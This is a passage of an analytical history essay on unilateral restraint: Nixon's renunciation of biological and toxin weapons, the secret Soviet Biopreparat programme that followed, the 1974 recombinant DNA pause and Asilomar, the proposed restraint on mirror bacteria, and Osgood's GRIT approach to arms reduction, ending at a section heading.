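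| Renounce toxin weapons | Do research for defence | It might reopen the argument over chemical weapons |

When the group met on 29 January 1970, Kissinger asked whether keeping all toxins would in effect nullify Nixon's decision on biological weapons. McRae worried that the United States would get back into biological production "by the back door", since a factory that grew bacteria for their toxins could also grow them as weapons. Frank Shakespeare, who ran the government's overseas information agency, thought keeping the toxins would undermine the entire effect of Nixon's statement.

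Limiting the army to synthetic toxins would have fit the wording of the November decision. But people would have had to trust that the United States had synthesized a given toxin, because they could not tell from the finished product how it was made. On 14 February 1970 the White House announced that Nixon had renounced all toxin weapons, however they were made.

A government has good reason to choose a broad rule over one with subtle exceptions when its rivals cannot inspect whether it is keeping its promise. Keeping a few pounds of poison would have given suspicious foreigners a reason to doubt the whole renunciation, and giving it up would hardly weaken the American military. The physical changes were easier to believe than the legal distinctions. By the end of January, Fort Detrick had cut its research by about a third and its staff by about 15%. The health department took over Pine Bluff's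 biological plant in 1971, and the army destroyed its stocks over about three years.

### Which reasons mattered most

The documents most strongly support the explanation that officials doubted the weapons' military usefulness. These doubts appear in the staff papers, Kissinger's questions, and the arguments of Laird and DuBridge. Kissinger was scornful even of the incapacitating agents, which some officers thought humane, and told the council that they were lethal to anyone without two nurses.

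Tucker argues that Nixon's stated reasons, that biological weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics, were "demonstrably false". None of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, and field trials had shown that they behaved fairly predictably. In one Pacific test in 1964, an aircraft released a cloud 32 miles long that stayed infectious for more than 60 miles.

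These trials undermine the public explanation more than the private one. They showed that germs could cover a huge area, which an attacker would want to know. But germs were still a poor means of retaliation, because the incubation period was no shorter and a hidden attacker was no easier to identify. Wheeler's opponents could have accepted every result from the Pacific and still thought the arsenal useless for retaliation, its official purpose.

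The next reason, which is hard to separate from the first, was the nuclear arsenal. The staff thought lethal germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear exchange, and the options paper listed nuclear deterrence as a reason to limit the program to research. American officials were comparing germs with a nuclear fallback that was faster, more reliable and already paid for. A country without nuclear weapons might have judged germs very differently.

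Another motive, which Laird stated explicitly, was to protect the chemical arsenal. He complained to the council that people who opposed biological warfare also opposed chemical warfare, which he considered necessary for deterrence, and he wanted the two separated. The first instruction in the secret order was to stop using the combined term "chemical and biological warfare", and Laird repeated it in a December memorandum to other agencies. He also wrote there that the United States had no biological warfare capability, although the army had not yet destroyed its stocks. Wright sees the policy partly as a compromise that gave up the least useful weapons and preserved the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. If Laird hoped to save the chemical programme from its critics, he only partly succeeded. Mauroni complains that Congress kept treating chemical and biological weapons together and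 made it much harder to modernise the chemical ones.

Public image explains the timing and presentation better than the choice of weapon. Laird and Kissinger both cited public concern when they asked for the review. Nixon told the council that public relations were very important and wanted a positive statement presenting the decision as the right kind of leadership. Tucker suggests that Nixon hoped to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War. That is plausible, but Nixon could have given up nerve gas for good publicity as well. He chose the programme that his defence secretary was willing to lose. Image probably decided the matter for toxins, where the military stakes were tiny.

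The least documented reason is the wish to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap deterrent. Han Swyter, a former Pentagon adviser, made this argument at a National Academy of Sciences symposium in October 1969. He reasoned that the United States was strong because it could afford nuclear and conventional forces that most countries couldn't, so the spread of cheap weapons of mass destruction would reduce its advantage. Wright thinks this motive may have been decisive, and Tucker also finds it plausible. On this view, Nixon was trying to persuade other governments that biological weapons weren't worth acquiring, even though the secret trials suggested that they could kill on a huge scale.

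Kissinger touched on the idea on 30 October, when he asked whether countries could develop biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everybody agreed they could. But the agencies did not list it among their arguments for and against keeping biological weapons, and nobody raised it in the minutes of 18 November. Officials might have avoided it in public for fear of advertising the weapons, but they had less reason to avoid it in top secret papers. Its absence from those papers is therefore evidence against it being the main motive.

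### How much the scientists mattered

In a 2009 case study, Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan concluded that Nixon had made a calculation rather than a moral choice. Other accounts give more credit to scientists, especially Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) begins its account with Kissinger running into Meselson, his former colleague, at an airport. Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition, and the foundation presents their reservations as part of what Kissinger learned.

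The foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation, and it wrongly says he stopped all research. The airport meeting also doesn't explain why Laird wrote to Kissinger in April, or why his office preferred defensive research. The officials said little about morality. On 30 October Kissinger asked whether moral objections would keep the United States from using germs first even if it could hide the attack. Ronald Spiers of the State Department answered that he could see some circumstances for using them first, though he thought the country would also be using nuclear weapons by then.

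Yet minutes are poor evidence of private persuasion, because officials tend to justify a decision to each other on security grounds, whatever their original motive. Meselson did have access to Kissinger. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes among its key documents a privately circulated paper on the Geneva Protocol from September 1969 and another on toxins from January 1970. Both appeared while the government was deciding those questions, which is consistent with influence but doesn't establish it.

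Tucker and Mahan's explanation fits the decision of 18 November best, but it allows for some influence by Meselson and his colleagues. Scientists had protested for years about herbicides, tear gas and open-air tests, which helped make the programme a political liability. Government scientists raised many of the technical doubts about its military value. Nixon's advisers could then weigh a small military loss against a real political gain, even if they didn't share the scientists' moral objections.

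## What did the Soviet Union do after the American renunciation?

The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in April 1972, then spent almost two decades building the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is a very strong example for opponents of unilateral restraint, but it doesn't settle whether Nixon was wrong to renounce biological weapons, because the Soviet Union might have built the programme anyway.

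### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had quietly given up its own biological weapons in the 1950s, and it proposed the treaty banning them in July 1969. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, and American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg writes that they deleted two key parts of the British draft, its ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection.

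The resulting Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. This weakness was expected, since Vannoy had warned Kissinger about inspection. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

### How a failing programme grew

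The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and was doing badly by the late 1960s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, who said it was so unproductive that military commanders considered ending it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, much as Nixon's staff did. Soviet biology was also backward, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics.

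The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped to save the programme. He wanted money to catch up with Western genetic engineering, and in 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee about its use in weapons. Zilinskas's source is Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected. Pasechnik had heard about the memorandum from friends but never read it. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal. Ovchinnikov's main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme and had to defend it against officers who saw no need for it.

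Leitenberg says the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a little over three months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. A secret edict that year ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation that reported to the military. About 15% of the work at its institutes was civilian, to provide cover, according to Leitenberg's lecture slides for the University of Maryland (2013). At Vector, its virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive, though Domaradskij thought any adult could have guessed.

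Biopreparat's scientists tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics and to change the surfaces of microbes so that vaccines and diagnostic tests would fail. In a project called Hunter, they tried to hide a virus inside a bacterium, so that antibiotics would kill the bacterium and release the virus. The ministries of defence, health and agriculture ran other parts of the programme, including work on livestock and crop diseases. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all. Seven or eight were reserve plants, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

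Much of this information comes from defectors, and others have disputed some of their claims. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and wrote a memoir. He described a plant that could produce two tons of anthrax a day, but a British inspector who had seen it told a reviewer for The New York Review of Books that this meant two tons of spores suspended in water, far less than two tons of dry powder. Experts the reviewer consulted also thought Alibek's figure for smallpox production, 80 to 100 tons a year, was improbably high. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the programme, found that Soviet engineers never completed or tested a system for delivering germs by SS-18 missile.

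Alibek estimated the workforce at 60,000, close to the 65,000 that Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes from the 2012 history. The similar figure lends his estimate some support, though the two historians also relied heavily on interviews with former programme workers.

The programme achieved less than its size suggests. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents along with ways to deliver them, but the stockpile still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains. The military could spread them with spray tanks on medium bombers or with small bombs dropped from aircraft. Neither method could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the targets were in Europe and China.

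### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city. By Alibek's account, a technician had removed a clogged filter and left a note about it, but his supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook, and the next shift started the machines without a filter. At least 68 people died, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), although the first report to reach the West gave a figure of about a thousand. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and KGB officers posing as doctors took false death certificates to the victims' families.

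The Carter and Reagan administrations complained six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were damaging the convention. Without a right of inspection, the Americans could do little more. Meselson, the Harvard biologist, led scientific investigations of the outbreak for more than a decade. The truth did not come out until 1992, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*.

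Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Inspectors who visited in January 1991 found clear evidence of it, although their hosts tried to mislead them.

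Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to end, but he kept the generals who had run it. Talks about access to the military laboratories had collapsed by 1996. Zilinskas wrote twenty years later that the laboratories were as secret as in Soviet times and that Russia again denied ever having had an offensive programme.

### Did Soviet officials think Nixon was lying?

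All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings where officers told them, without ever presenting evidence, that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that his visit had been superficial. Soviet officials explained the closures by saying that the Americans had moved the weapons work to universities and private companies.

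Alibek came to think that the most senior officials "must have known all along" that this was false, because their intelligence services had found nothing, and that they kept up the story to motivate the scientists. Zilinskas agrees that the heads of the intelligence services would have known, but doubts that they told everyone who helped make the decision. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the generals get money for new weapons.

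Still, some officers may have sincerely believed it. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", which would exploit inherited differences between populations. Such an article in a Soviet journal would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet readers could easily have assumed the same of the American one. People who were hiding weapons work behind civilian institutes would also have found it easy to imagine Americans doing the same.

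### The American deception

The American government had given Soviet intelligence a reason to doubt Nixon. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army passed it false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of the year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Raymond Garthoff (2000) asked whether the Americans had been too clever.

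In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and say it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. They also suggest it may have led to the huge expansion of work on anthrax. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that he thought it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. None of the people he and Zilinskas interviewed had heard of it, and he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers available to him.

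This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision, and Zilinskas concedes that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about high-level decisions. The timing also fits well, because the false reports were arriving while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case.

Soviet leaders already had other motives, which is a better reason to doubt that the deception mattered much. Garthoff found an archive reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match a large American programme, which existed at the time. Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology whatever the Americans were doing. The false reports may have helped Smirnov win over sceptical officers, but they probably didn't create the Soviet programme.

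Nixon was telling the world that the United States had given up biological weapons while another part of his government was telling Moscow that it hadn't. The case therefore can't show whether a rival will follow when a state gives up a weapon.

### The case that restraint failed

The writer Ed Regis called Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union and others kept their programmes. Regis is right if the aim was to get the Soviet Union to stop. A more serious charge is that the renunciation made the Soviet programme bigger.

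The American renunciation could have spurred the Soviet programme's growth by offering Soviet leaders a monopoly on biological weapons. Leitenberg's University of Maryland slides list the chance of a unilateral advantage among the possible motives, and Zilinskas thinks the generals hoped to surprise the Americans with weapons against which they had no defence. The replacement rate should include only the growth that the American decision caused, not the whole programme of 65,000 people.

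There are good reasons to think that the American renunciation caused a small share of the Soviet weapons work that followed. Soviet weapons designers tended to copy American designs. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969, and the Soviet germ bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design. If the United States had continued, Soviet scientists would have had more to copy, and Ovchinnikov could have pointed to a real threat. Meselson had warned Kissinger in 1969 that an American programme would pioneer techniques for other countries to use. But a continuing American programme would also have denied the Soviet Union any hope of a monopoly, and nobody outside Russia knows how much weight the generals gave that hope.

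The renunciation may also have weakened the treaty. Once the United States had decided to destroy its weapons regardless, it could not offer to give them up in return for inspections, and it had less reason to insist on inspections. Inspections might well have helped, since Politburo members began discussing destroying their biological stockpiles in November 1986, when they expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors, although they meant to keep the rest of the programme.

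But this argument holds only if the Soviet Union would have accepted inspectors in 1971 had the Americans demanded them. Russian negotiators were still keeping inspectors out of their military laboratories in the mid-1990s, when their country was much weaker. A firm American demand would more likely have led to no treaty. The United States also rejected a draft verification system in 2001, so its reluctance to press for inspections may have had little to do with Nixon's decision.

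### The case that it succeeded

Defenders of the renunciation can reply that American security never depended on Soviet compliance. Most of Nixon's advisers had reasoned similarly, and their view held up fairly well after the discovery of Biopreparat. The hardest case for it is Zilinskas's scenario in which the Soviet military would use plague or smallpox against the survivors of a nuclear war. A nuclear threat can't deter an attack that comes after the missiles have been launched. An American stock of anthrax wouldn't have deterred it either, though vaccines might have saved lives.

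American troops and allies in Europe were within range of a Soviet attack, so the defenders overstate their case if they mean that Soviet cheating was harmless. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack. They needed better defences, which the renunciation allowed.

No later president reversed Nixon's decision. Until 1989 this is weak evidence that he was right, because American officials didn't know how badly the Soviet Union was cheating. Their response after Pasechnik's defection is better evidence, because they protested and sought inspections but did not rebuild the arsenal. But by then the Soviet Union was falling apart and the convention bound the United States, so rebuilding would have done serious political damage and served little military purpose.

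Tucker, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, finds Regis's verdict too harsh for a different reason. He thinks many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Meselson makes the same claim in PBS's *Plague War*, but concedes that some countries sought them anyway. Neither man names the countries he has in mind.

To test the claim, historians would need to know which governments considered biological weapons before and after 1969, and why they went ahead or didn't. Tucker would be right if several of them had shelved their plans because of the American decision or the treaty that followed. A low number of programmes wouldn't be enough to show this, because some countries lose interest for their own reasons, as Britain did in the 1950s. The count would also be doubtful, because Western intelligence badly underestimated the largest programme,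 the Soviet Union's.

The Soviet records of 1969 to 1971, which the Russian government still keeps closed, would be better evidence on whether Nixon made things worse. If Smirnov told the generals that the Americans had stopped competing, the renunciation did real harm. If he told them that the Americans were still secretly at work, the double agent's reports are more to blame than Nixon's decision.

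## How did the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research hold among competing laboratories?

The biologists who paused some of their own experiments in 1974 knew most of their rivals personally, and several of those rivals had joined in calling for the pause. This put them in an easier position than Nixon's advisers, who couldn't see into Soviet laboratories.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism with enzymes and joining it to DNA from another. The second piece is often a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their own chromosome. Once the joined DNA is inside a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants copy the foreign gene as they multiply.

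Accounts of the pause often run together three events, and only the first was restraint by a single actor.

| Event | What happened | What could stop a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Berg's halt, late 1971 | One Stanford laboratory gave up an experiment with a tumour virus | Nothing |
| Open letter, July 1974 | Eleven scientists asked everyone to defer two types of experiment | Colleagues' disapproval |
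| Asilomar conference, February 1975 | Participants ended the pause and proposed safety rules | From 1976, the loss of government research money |

### Berg stops alone

Berg, a biochemist, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course in 1971. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed that escaped bacteria might spread cancer and telephoned Berg to object.

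Berg was outraged at first, according to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast that interviewed several participants. But after talking to colleagues, he couldn't convince himself that there was no risk. He would have accepted a risk to himself alone, but he didn't think he had the right to accept it for others. He halted the experiment that winter.

In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the historian Yi (2025) describes what Berg's laboratory lost as a result. In 1972 Mertz helped to show that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves sticky ends on the DNA it cuts, so pieces cut this way join easily. She used it to build hybrids of SV40 and a plasmid, then sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria. In November Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF),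 discussed her published technique at a conference. By March 1973 they had used EcoRI to clone DNA in bacteria. Later that year they cloned frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, and Berg found out only afterwards.

Berg's rivals therefore made the scientific advance he had given up, as race logic predicts, but their experiments were less dangerous. Cohen and Boyer used no tumour virus, and Yi notes that their work could have produced dangerous bacteria but not a dangerous new virus, while Mertz's could have produced both.

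But Berg had stopped only the last step. His laboratory kept improving the tools, and Mertz's discovery cut the number of enzymes needed from six to two. She told the Science History Institute that a bright high school student could then have done the procedure. By 1974, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists were asking for plasmids to do the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg was "really shocked". His halt may have delayed the experiment by a couple of years, but if he had done nothing more, others would probably have done nearly all the work he gave up.

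### From one laboratory to a whole field

Boyer announced the first cloning results at a conference in June 1973. Some of the younger scientists there were worried, partly because the plasmids carried antibiotic resistance. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. Berg's earlier decision to stop alone had given his rivals an opening, but Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the conference, later wrote that his halt was widely known and had helped to prompt this response.

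The committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For experiments that joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA, as Morrow's had, the signatories asked only for careful thought. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they had no power to punish anyone who carried on.

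### How well it held, and why

Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that "the moratorium was universally observed." The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* repeats the claim, as does Grace (2015) in *The Asilomar Conference*, citing Berg. The claim therefore rests largely on the word of two people who organised the effort and were proud of it. Nobody inspected laboratories, and nobody in the West could have known what the Soviet Union's secret weapons scientists were doing with the same techniques. Still, Yi, who is much more critical of the scientists and describes a later breach of the safety rules in detail, reports no breach of the pause.

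The pause required little of laboratories. Biologists could keep working with frog or fruit fly genes. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, later said that the committee had asked for less on animal DNA because a stronger request would have been harder to get accepted. The signatories had also asked for an international meeting early the following year, so a laboratory that cheated would have gained only a few months on its rivals.

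The field was also small. The zoologist Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, told the Science History Institute that the signatories could call on everyone to stop because "basically they knew everybody". The signatories also controlled a scarce material. Cohen's plasmid was at first the only one known to work for such experiments, so newcomers had to write to ask for it. When Berg asked callers what they planned to do, he found some had never thought about the danger.

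The signatories' prestige must have helped. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky compared the list to a Who's Who of molecular biology. But it probably mattered more that they included Boyer and Cohen, who were among those with the most to gain from continuing. A laboratory that stopped in July 1974 could see that the leaders of the race had stopped too. This put it in the left-hand column of the prisoner's dilemma table, where continuing still has the higher payoff but stopping no longer means falling behind.

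A biologist who broke the pause would also have struggled to benefit in secret, because scientists earn credit by publishing, and a paper describing the experiment would have revealed the breach. A weapons programme or a company with trade secrets can benefit from its work without publishing it.

Grace also lists the power of funders, the fear of legislation and the risk of lawsuits among the reasons that the wider effort succeeded. These explain the later rules better than they explain the pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for over 90% of the research by Baltimore's estimate, did not enforce the pause, as Grace points out. Its director did promise prompt action on the day the committee announced its letter, so a scientist who depended on NIH grants might have hesitated to break the pause. Lawyers did not frighten scientists about liability until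 February 1975, when the pause had already held for seven months.

### Asilomar

About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. Baltimore told them at the start that they would not discuss military uses or the genetic engineering of people. For much of the first two days they presented discoveries to each other. Alex Capron, one of the few lawyers there, noticed that after each session people queued at the only payphone to tell their laboratories about the new work.

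The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Roger Dworkin warned that the law required employers to keep workplaces free from hazards, and did not qualify this duty with the word "reasonably". Scientists and their universities could face multi-million-dollar lawsuits, which juries with no scientific training would help to decide. The organisers drafted proposals overnight, and the participants approved them by a large majority the next morning, just before they had to vacate the building.

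The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1975) recommended that most of the work resume under four levels of containment. At the lowest level, scientists would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks, shower on leaving and use bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory. Some experiments would still have to wait, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

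James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed any regulation, and said he had been a "jackass" to sign. He objected to rules based on risks that nobody could quantify. Cohen objected to the procedure. The organisers wanted to finish their statement after the meeting, and he voted against letting them present it as a consensus. Grace quotes a book by Henry Bourne in which Cohen remembered seeing only two other hands raised, those of Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, although Bourne put a question mark after Lederberg's name. Lederberg's opposition would be surprising, because Berg had consulted him before halting his own experiment in 1971.

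The Asilomar vote may exaggerate how much the participants agreed. Cohen thought people with contrary views were afraid to voice them, and Boyer called the conference a nightmare. From the other side, the activist group Science for the People compared it to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes. But the dissenters at the conference were arguing about the rules for resuming the research. Watson hated waiting but did so, and later recalled that it had delayed him by a couple of years rather than a few months.

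### Who bore the cost

Mertz lost her thesis project because Berg called a halt in 1971, before any moratorium. She told the Science History Institute that this was distressing and that, as "a lowly grad student", she had no say. In a 1977 interview that Yi quotes, however, she described giving up the project as her own choice. She said she had heard a lot about the social dangers of genetic engineering as a student at MIT and wanted no part in it. Berg's decision probably matched her own doubts, but she was giving up a discovery that could have made her career, while he already ran a famous laboratory.

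The pause did not stop competition for ownership of the cloning technique. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent and named only Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Robert Helling, who had worked with them, protested that even the narrowest list should also include himself, Morrow, Mertz and her co-author Ronald Davis. Cohen and Boyer had both signed the 1974 letter, but the application didn't break their promise, which covered only experiments. Berg still feared that news of it would derail the safety talks.

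Delaying research could also have harmed patients. At a 1973 safety meeting, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would slow the search for ways to control cancer. Even if five or ten people died, he said, that might be a small loss compared with the lives the research would save. His argument assumes that an accident would kill only a handful of people, which Pollack doubted.

### Companies and the race for insulin

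The NIH rules did not bind companies that used their own money, but Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that industry complied anyway. Berg thought companies feared pickets outside their laboratories if neighbours learned they were ignoring the rules, and could afford safer buildings than universities. His explanation is plausible, but both it and the claim that industry complied are again the organisers' recollections.

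Yi describes a breach of the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene, in which universities competed with Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded in 1976. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher cloned rat insulin genes with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones, though it eventually destroyed them. It then published a similar experiment that used a certified plasmid and was finished only three weeks after certification. Some people suspected that the scientists had not done this experiment as described. If they were right, publication is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a team can do forbidden work early, then repeat or misreport it once the rules allow it.

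This breach of the guidelines came two years after the pause had ended, when the incentives had changed. Insulin was worth a lot of money, several teams were close, and the rules had no fixed end date. A visitor to Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules, which applied to natural human DNA because it might carry unknown viruses. Boyer arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, so Genentech didn't need the high-security laboratory that a natural human gene would have required. In 1978 its scientists and their partners produced human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's competing group had to take its work on rat genes to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Yi thinks that without Asilomar a different team might have produced human insulin first.

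Genentech's success is a stronger argument for the rules than universal obedience would have been. The company had a fallback that removed the particular danger the NIH was worried about without requiring it to give up its goal. But its success also made stronger restraint less likely. Members of Congress had considered banning the research, and Berg believed they lost interest once investors saw money in it.

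### What success amounted to

After twenty years and millions of experiments, Berg and Singer could find no documented hazard to public health from recombinant DNA research, and by then most of the work was unregulated. The NIH had begun relaxing its rules in late 1978. The effort improved everyday safety, because many biochemists had entered the field without training in handling microbes, and experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pour gallons of live culture down the sink.

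It is much less clear that the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The geneticist George Church told Grace that later tests had found a flaw in the weakened bacteria, an important part of the plan. Scientists had disabled the bacteria by removing genes for making certain nutrients, but the bacteria could survive on the contents of other bacteria that had broken open. Halving the number of escapes would halve the harm from a mild infection, but Grace points out that with a catastrophic one it might only postpone disaster by a month.

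The scientists might not have kept waiting, either. Grace doubts they would have accepted a long halt over a moderate, unproven risk, because many wanted to continue their research and avoid outside regulation. Berg noticed that they readily saw dangers in each other's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that it was easy for him to worry because he didn't need the technique for his own work.

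The pause therefore shows that competing scientists can stop together for a few months without enforcement. It is little evidence of what they would do if the danger proved real and they might have to wait for decades. The safety rules became less burdensome as the evidence came in, so the laboratories never had to choose between giving up the research permanently and accepting a serious risk.

### Mirror bacteria

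A more recent call for restraint has no such end in sight. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each to build their proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

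Like Berg, some of the scientists who opposed creating mirror life had worked towards it themselves. But they asked for something closer to a renunciation than a moratorium, since the restraint would continue by default. They made it easier to accept by exempting research on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to useful drugs.

The 1974 pause covered experiments that Berg's colleagues could have done immediately. In contrast, Adamala and her co-authors called for restraint on mirror bacteria when they thought that making one was at least a decade away. Their call is only two years old in late 2026, so even perfect compliance so far would be weak evidence that it can hold. It will face a harder test when a laboratory is close enough to succeed and believes that another one is closer.

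## Do rivals follow when a state stops first?

Governments rarely know each other as well as the biologists of 1974 did, so a state that stops first has to persuade a suspicious rival that it is sincere. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a plan for doing this, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT).

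Under GRIT, a government announces a small step, such as closing a base, and invites its rival to respond in whatever way it likes. It then takes the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger. If not, the government continues taking small steps for a while. It always keeps enough weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack and to resist an invasion, so a rival that exploits the process gains little.

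Osgood saw the arms race itself as a reason for hope. He told a Harvard audience that the great powers were geared to respond to each other, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a student newspaper's report of the talk. If each side matches the other's new weapons, it might also match the other's cuts. But fear pushes a government to match a rival's new missile, whereas the government can accept a rival's cut without making one of its own.

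### Why actions persuade when words don't

Suppose a government thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival sincerely wants to stop racing. A peace speech from the rival shouldn't change that estimate, because a rival that planned to cheat would make the same speech. Now suppose the rival scraps some useful weapons, which a sincere government would do 60% of the time and an insincere one 10%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is sincere rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. A second such step would raise it to 90%, if an insincere government that had taken the first were still only 10% likely to take the second.

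These numbers are invented, but they show why Osgood wanted a series of steps. This government needs 80% confidence to stop in Grace's stag hunt, which it would reach after two steps but not after one.

A step is more credible when it requires a sacrifice, because bluffers are less willing to make one. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of sacrifice, sinking costs and tying hands. A state that destroys weapons sinks costs, because it takes the loss at once. A state that makes a public promise ties its hands, and loses reputation only if it breaks its word. A state that gives up something it has finished using loses very little either way, so its rival learns little from the step.

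Even a convincing signal works only on a rival that is racing out of fear, not on one in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

### Five attempts

| Dates | What stopped | Rival's response | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | Soviet nuclear tests | The United States and Britain stopped seven months later, when treaty talks began | The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States two weeks later |
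| 1985–87 | Soviet nuclear tests | The United States kept testing | The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 |
| 1969–87 | American production of chemical weapons | The Soviet Union kept producing them until 1987, by its own account | The United States resumed in December 1987, and both agreed to stop in 1990 |
| 1991 | American deployment of most short-range nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union announced similar cuts eight days later | Both made large cuts, but never signed a treaty on these weapons |
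| 2022 onwards | American missile tests that destroy satellites | Russia and China voted against a UN resolution urging every state to stop | The pledge still stood in late 2026 but was not law |

### Two Soviet test halts

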